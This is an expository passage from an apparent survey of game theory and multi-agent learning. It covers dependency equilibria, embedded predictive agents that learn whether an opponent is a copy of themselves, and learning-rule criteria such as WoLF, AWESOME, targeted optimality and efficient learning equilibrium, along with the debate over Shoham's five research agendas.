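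The best argument for cooperating is that agents who cooperate get more. The agent knows before it chooses that exact copies get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. The payoff of 5 that the friend has in mind never occurs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, although the agent's reasoning is a process inside it. An agent that ignores what this process reveals about similar processes makes less accurate predictions.

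A causal theorist can reply that cooperators do well only because their partners happen to cooperate, and that each of them would have got 5 by defecting. The dispute therefore depends on whether it makes sense to ask what an agent would have got by choosing differently from its copy. This question is hard to make sense of if the copy is exact, but easier if q is 0.9, because the two then sometimes choose differently.

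People disagree less about what a designer should do. A designer who writes a program before someone copies it should make it cooperate with a copy of itself, because the designer's choice causes both programs' actions. *Functional decision theory* tells the agent to reason similarly, as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. But the agent must then work out what would have happened if a deterministic procedure had given a different output, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that there is no well-defined mathematics for this yet.

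### Dependency equilibria

If each player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, we need a different definition of equilibrium. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts with a probability distribution over joint actions. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff when the player conditions on taking it. For example, the following distribution is a dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma:

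| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| **Defect** | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Whichever action a player takes, the other takes the same one with probability 5/7, so cooperating and defecting both have an expected payoff of 15/7, or about 2.14. This isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the test for one holds a player's beliefs about the other fixed when it switches actions. A player told to cooperate would then expect 27/7, or about 3.86, from defecting.

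Mutual cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but the definition needs an extra step because we can't condition on an action that has probability 0. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. Their actions always match, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. This holds however small the probability of defection is, and Spohn uses the limit as that probability approaches 0.

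Spohn proves that any joint action is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Up-Right therefore qualifies in the Up-Down game. But some very bad outcomes in other games are also dependency equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, suppose each player is certain of missing the other, whichever event they choose. Both options are then worth 0, so never meeting is a dependency equilibrium, although it is worse for both players than any Nash equilibrium.

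Most games have far more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) explains that in a typical game, the Nash equilibria are isolated points, while the dependency equilibria belong to a continuous set with many dimensions. We can predict little from the concept unless we know how the players' beliefs came to be linked.

Spohn first thought of the idea 24 years before the 2007 paper and put it aside, because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's. Spohn later answered that two events can be correlated because they have a common cause. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two prisoners who have committed crimes together for years. They may have come to expect the same choice from each other, and needn't stop expecting it when the police put them in separate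 cells.

A causal theorist may object that a free choice has no earlier causes within the model, so the two choices can't have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues reply that decision theory itself explains choices by the agent's beliefs and desires, and the players' beliefs and desires can influence each other before they choose. This explains how the choices could be correlated, but it doesn't fully answer the argument for defecting, because Spohn allows that players are free to break the link between them and that they defect if they do. A player who believed they could break it alone would expect a payoff of 5.

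### Agents that predict themselves

An agent could get its probability q by learning one model of everything that happens, including its own actions, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes. Each hypothesis in the model is a *universe*, which specifies the agent's policy and how everything else behaves, including the other agents. The agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule after each action it takes and each observation. It predicts what follows an action by conditioning on having taken that action. Its *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected discounted payoff under these predictions.

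In the paper's example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy of itself.

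Suppose each agent starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is a copy, and thinks an unrelated agent would be less likely to keep defecting with each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated agent would have defected throughout | Belief that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 31% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 43% |
| 3 | 21.25% | 54% |

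The copies defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. But if they start with a 5 per cent belief that they are copies of each other, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that an unrelated agent would defect forever, their belief never rises above about 34 per cent, so they defect forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for a high starting belief that another agent is a copy, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the simpler hypothesis can still be false for a particular opponent.

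The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which everyone sees everyone's actions. It has two conditions:

- Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, which here means that it gives some weight to the universe the agents are actually in, including the agent's own policy.
- Each agent's model gives every possible history, and every action the agent could take, a positive probability. Otherwise conditioning on some actions would be impossible.

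The agents then approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each plays an embedded best response to its own model and all the models predict actual play correctly. They approach it because their predictions become accurate, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In the example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this kind, and the agents' priors determine which one they reach.

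Agents that predict accurately may still disagree about what would happen if someone took an action that nobody takes. In an *embedded equilibrium*, they evaluate such actions using one shared account of how their policies are related. The paper proves that play approaches an embedded equilibrium if the agents also have identical models.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if agents see only part of what happens or don't know how payoffs work. Agents who meet the two conditions still approach a version of subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. But any set of policies that don't randomise is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent may wrongly believe that changing its behaviour would be disastrous and never test that belief. Subjective versions of Nash equilibrium have the same problem in this setting.

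The theorems also assume that agents plan over an unlimited future. Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead need a further condition, which fails for the broad, simplicity-based priors that the paper recommends. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes don't need this condition.

No computer can run the ideal agents in the paper, which rely on a shared reflective oracle or a similar device. Like these agents, language models learn to predict sequences that mix actions and observations, but they do so by adjusting their parameters on batches of data rather than by exact Bayesian updating over a single history. According to the paper, any practical approximation with neural networks will probably lack a grain of truth, and it is an open question how much of the benefit would survive.

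## Standards for judging a whole learning rule

When several agents learn at once, the right policy for one can change as the others learn. Several researchers have therefore proposed judging the learning rule that produces the policies. They disagree mainly over whether to judge a rule by the policy it settles on or by the payoffs it earns.

### Settling down and responding well

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, judged learning rules by two requirements. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, defines them as follows:

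- *Rationality*: if the other players' policies converge to stationary policies, the learner's policy converges to a best response to them.
- *Convergence*: the learner's policy converges to a stationary policy, at least when the other players use learning rules from some specified class.

Bowling mostly checks convergence in self-play. Older methods met only one of the two requirements. Q-learning finds a best response to a stationary opponent, but it can't converge to a policy that randomises, so two Q-learners never converge in matching pennies. Littman's minimax-Q always converges to an equilibrium policy in zero-sum games, so in rock-paper-scissors it keeps randomising evenly even against an opponent who almost always throws Rock.

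Together, the two requirements lead to a Nash equilibrium, although neither is defined in terms of one. If every player's rule meets the rationality requirement and all their policies converge, each player has settled on a best response to the others, which is what a Nash equilibrium is.

In Bowling and Veloso's own method, WoLF ("win or learn fast"), each player follows its payoff gradient, taking small steps when it is winning and larger ones when it is losing. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. A player can therefore be winning while earning less than its equilibrium payoff. In one of Bowling's examples, a player earns 1.02, below its equilibrium payoff of 1.5, but it is winning because its equilibrium policy would earn only 0.7 against this opponent.

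In matching pennies, players using WoLF spiral in towards the equilibrium instead of circling it. The table shows one lap when losing players move twice as fast as winning ones.

| | Row player shows heads | Column player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 90% |
| After a quarter of a lap | 78% | 50% |
| After half a lap | 50% | 30% |
| After three quarters | 36% | 50% |
| After a full lap | 50% | 60% |

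A player is winning here exactly when its policy is moving away from the equilibrium, so it moves away slowly and comes back quickly. Each lap multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the square of the ratio between the slow and fast speeds, which is 1/4 in this case. Bowling proves that policies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game, even if only one player uses WoLF and the other moves at a constant speed.

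The proof assumes infinitely small steps and players who can see each other's probabilities. Each player must also know an equilibrium policy, which usually depends on the other player's payoffs, so the rule isn't uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. Bowling and Veloso also designed a practical version that learns from the rewards it receives and doesn't need this information, but the evidence that this version converges comes from experiments.

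### Adapting or retreating

Conitzer and Sandholm (2007), in *AWESOME*, describe the first learning rule proved to meet both requirements with any finite number of players and actions. They had first presented it in 2003. Its name stands for "adapt when everybody is stationary, otherwise move to equilibrium". Players know the game and see one another's actions, but not the probabilities behind them. They play in blocks of rounds called epochs:

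1. Before play begins, compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. All players who use AWESOME must compute the same one.
2. Play your part in it. After each epoch, compare how often every player, including you, took each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If all the differences are within a tolerance, continue.
3. Otherwise, choose one action at random and play it throughout the next epoch.
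4. After that epoch, and each later one, switch if another action would have done significantly better against the others' observed frequencies.
5. From the second of these epochs on, also compare each player's frequencies with those from the epoch before. If anyone's have changed by more than a tolerance, forget everything and return to step 2.

Chance alone will sometimes make a stationary player seem to have changed. The epochs grow longer as the tolerances shrink, which prevents endless false alarms. Halving a tolerance requires more than four times as many rounds, because the random variation in a frequency falls only with the square root of the number of rounds.

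An AWESOME player also monitors its own actions, so that copies restart together. As a result, once the tolerance is small, switching to a better action in step 4 counts as a change and causes a restart. The player therefore settles on a best response only if the action it picks at random in step 3 is already a best response. With three actions and one best response, that takes three attempts on average, but with thousands of actions it could take a very long time.

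Conitzer and Sandholm prove that AWESOME converges with probability 1 to a best response against players who eventually become stationary, and to a Nash equilibrium in self-play. In their experiments, it also converged in a game where fictitious play cycles forever, but both copies started at the equilibrium and never left it, so the result is weak evidence that AWESOME learns well in self-play.

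In the prisoner's dilemma, AWESOME ends up defecting against tit-for-tat and earns 1 per round, although always cooperating would earn 3. It still meets both requirements, because they cover only stationary opponents and copies of AWESOME, and tit-for-tat is neither.

### Requiring good payoffs

Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that Bowling and Veloso's requirements concern how an agent plays and not what it earns. They also object that a rule can meet these requirements without performing well in any finite number of rounds. Their own standard begins with a class of opponents that the designer wants to do well against. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, give its later form for two players:

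- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent in the chosen class, the agent's average payoff is at least that of a best response, minus ε.
- *Safety*: against any opponent at all, it is at least the agent's security value, minus ε.
- *Auto-compatibility*: in self-play, the average payoffs are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would give one player more without giving the other less.

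In the 2004 version, the agent must achieve all this with probability at least 1 − δ, within a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the game and the range of its payoffs. The self-play requirement is also weaker in that version: each copy must get only about as much as in its worst Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, excluding any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. Two copies that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each, which meets the 2004 standard but not the 2007 one, because both would get 3 by cooperating.

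Even a small class of opponents can make it impossible to guarantee a best response. Suppose one opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, another cooperates until the agent first cooperates, and each then defects forever. An agent that doesn't know which one it faces has no safe first move, because either choice would permanently end cooperation with one of them. Powers and colleagues therefore require a learning rule to achieve only the best payoff still available after an initial period of exploration. The same problem arises for Arora and colleagues' policy regret when opponents never forgive.

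The 2004 algorithm is designed for stationary opponents. The agent starts by committing to the mixed strategy that would earn it the most if the opponent best-responded. If the opponent's action frequencies stay steady, the agent switches to a best response to them. If they don't, the agent keeps its commitment as long as the opponent is best-responding to it, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent play. Whenever the agent's average payoff falls below its security value, it plays its security policy for a while.

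Powers and Shoham tested it in a tournament of 200,000-round matches on a wide range of games. Averaged across the games, it earned the most against every opponent except a copy of itself, and its self-play score was a close second to another learner's. Its one clear weakness was that it always gave in to a program that never stopped leading.

In the 2007 algorithm, copies recognise each other by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds and then switching to another. This sequence works like a password, so if two designers wrote different rules that both met the standard, their agents might not get its benefits when playing each other. The standard would guarantee them only their security values unless each rule belonged to the other's target class.

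### Learning rules in equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between designers. They ask whether a designer would gain by choosing a different rule when the other designers keep theirs. The players don't know at first which game they are in. A pair of rules is an *efficient learning equilibrium* if, for every game in some class, it meets two conditions:

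- If both players follow their rules, each player's average payoff soon comes within ε of what it would get in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, or exceeds it.
- If one player departs from its rule, its average payoff soon stops being more than ε above what it would have earned by staying, with probability at least 1 − δ.

"Soon" means within a number of rounds that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions.

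Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an equilibrium exists if players can see each other's actions and payoffs. With k actions each, the two players first play all k² joint actions, which reveals the whole payoff table. They then compute and play a Nash equilibrium, using a shared procedure to choose one if there are several. If either player deviates, the other from then on plays whatever minimises the deviator's payoff.

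The punisher may have to start punishing before it has seen the whole payoff table. It assumes that each untried joint action gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, and corrects the entry if the actual payoff is higher. It makes at most k² such corrections, so it soon learns to punish effectively.

In a two-player game, a punisher can hold the deviator to its security value, and every Nash equilibrium gives a player at least that much. In the Up-Down game, the players settle on Down-Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. Punishment would hold them to 2 and 2/3, so neither gains by deviating. The row player can no longer teach the column player to choose Right by playing Up, because the column player treats Up as a deviation and answers with Left.

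If players can't see each other's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games that look the same to the row player.

| | Row player gets | Column player gets in game 1 | Column player gets in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top-Left** | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| **Top-Right** | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| **Bottom-Left** | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| **Bottom-Right** | 1 | 500 | 10 |

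The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom-Right in game 1 and Top-Left in game 2. Learning rules that meet the first condition must therefore lead to these outcomes most of the time. But in game 2, the column player can behave as if it were in game 1. The row player can't tell the difference and ends up playing Bottom, and the column player gets 10 instead of 9. Schipper's result about teaching an uncoupled learner uses the same kind of pretence.

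A harder objection is that agents must still choose an equilibrium, now among learning rules instead of actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game can serve as the basis of an efficient learning equilibrium, and they rely on the shared procedure to pick one. In the battle of the sexes, two separately written programs can still pick different events. Each then treats the other's choice as a deviation and begins to punish it. The two punishment strategies happen to form the game's mixed equilibrium, so each player averages 2/3, less than in either equilibrium they were trying to play.

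Safety can also conflict with learning equilibrium, as Powers and colleagues show with the game of chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, each driver's security value is 2. Against someone who always goes straight, a driver with a safe learning rule has to swerve nearly all the time to average 2. The other driver then averages close to 7, the highest payoff in the game. If both drivers use safe rules, at least one averages less than that and would gain by always going straight. Two safe learning rules can therefore never be in equilibrium in this game, so a designer has to decide which property matters more.

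### Five different questions

Shoham and colleagues argued in 2006 that much of the confusion came from researchers pursuing different goals without saying so. They identified five:

- *Computational*: using learning as a way to calculate something about a game, such as an equilibrium. Fictitious play began as such a method.
- *Descriptive*: explaining how people, animals or organisations learn, which requires evidence about their behaviour.
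- *Normative*: finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. The only example they knew of was Brafman and Tennenholtz's work.
- *Prescriptive, cooperative*: designing the parts of a decentralised system so that together they do well. Equilibrium seldom matters here, because the parts can't depart from the design.
- *Prescriptive, non-cooperative*: designing one agent that earns a high payoff against a particular class of opponents.

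For the last of these, Shoham and colleagues say that convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. They also criticise the common practice of inventing a learning rule and proving that it reaches an equilibrium of the one-shot game in certain cases. Such a proof doesn't show why anyone would use the rule, or whether anyone does.

Conitzer and Sandholm defend convergence as a minimum requirement. They argue that players who care almost entirely about the present have no use for the threats and promises of a repeated game. Repetition may also be only practice, as when a program trains by playing soccer repeatedly, with no real future payoffs to weigh. They also defend the rationality requirement, because opponents may be stationary if they are broken, hand-coded or satisfied with a modest payoff.

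Their argument shows that a learning rule should be able to reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game when the setting calls for it, but not that it must do so in every setting. A designer who knows that the players are patient has good reason to prefer a rule that can cooperate with tit-for-tat.

### Three replies

Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied to Shoham and colleagues in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, one of several replies published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that studying whether arbitrary learning rules converge is pointless. But economists mainly want to predict behaviour, including when people's play will look like an equilibrium. Assuming that the learning rules start in equilibrium "begs the question" for that purpose, because there is no reason to expect them to. This is a strong objection to the normative agenda as an explanation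 of behaviour, but it has less force if designers can agree on their rules beforehand.

Fudenberg and Levine also describe a case where teaching an opponent brings little benefit. If people from a large population meet at random and see only their own matches, a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, so maximising the current payoff is nearly optimal unless the player is extremely patient.

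They also doubt the example of the rock-paper-scissors championships. Suppose a third of the entrants always throw Rock, a third always throw Paper and a third always throw Scissors. Nobody randomises, but the population as a whole is in equilibrium because no policy does better than average against a random entrant. Somebody still wins the tournament, so the winner's policy is little evidence of whether equilibrium was a good prediction.

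Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thought the five agendas were too closely tied to game theory. In simulated robot soccer, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. We could describe this as a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium with the methods of the time. The useful question was which parts of the task to learn. In Stone's system, players learned how and where to pass without modeling their opponents.

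Stone also points out that teaching works only if the other agent learns, while an agent can learn without assuming that the others do. Single-agent methods may therefore be a reasonable first attempt even when their assumptions fail. Shoham and colleagues had said only that there was no prior reason to expect such methods to work, so they and Stone differ mostly in emphasis.

Karl Tuyls and Simon Parsons agreed with much of the article in their reply, which took the perspective of evolutionary game theory, the study of how successful policies spread through a population. Fudenberg and Levine give one reason this perspective is relevant to learning. A standard model of how policies spread can also approximate how a person's action probabilities change under a certain kind of reinforcement learning.

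### What recent work measures

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections has a stated goal that fits one of the five agendas. Zhang and colleagues' work on training populations of policies fits the computational agenda, and exploitability is a sensible measure of its success in zero-sum games. The poker agents in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* and *AlphaExploitem* come close to Powers and Shoham's standard, since both try to exploit weak opponents without giving up much safety. Lee and colleagues judged their discovered learning rule by its average score in tournaments, as Powers and Shoham had done.

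Work on coordination with strangers fits the list less well. The agents in Hanabi share a payoff, as in the cooperative agenda, but different people may have designed them, so nobody can impose one design on the whole team. Chirra and colleagues therefore reported separate scores for several kinds of unfamiliar partner.

The criticism of convergence still applies to some recent theory, such as Etesami's results on where players end up if they all use the same learning rule. These results are useful to someone who controls all the players or wants to predict what such learners will do. But they don't give an individual player a reason to adopt the rule, because they don't show how well it does against players using other rules.

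Measuring payoffs isn't enough to judge a learning rule either, because payoffs depend on the opponents. Whether Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents cooperated depended on which agents they trained with, so testing them in only one kind of group would have given a misleading impression of the learning rule.
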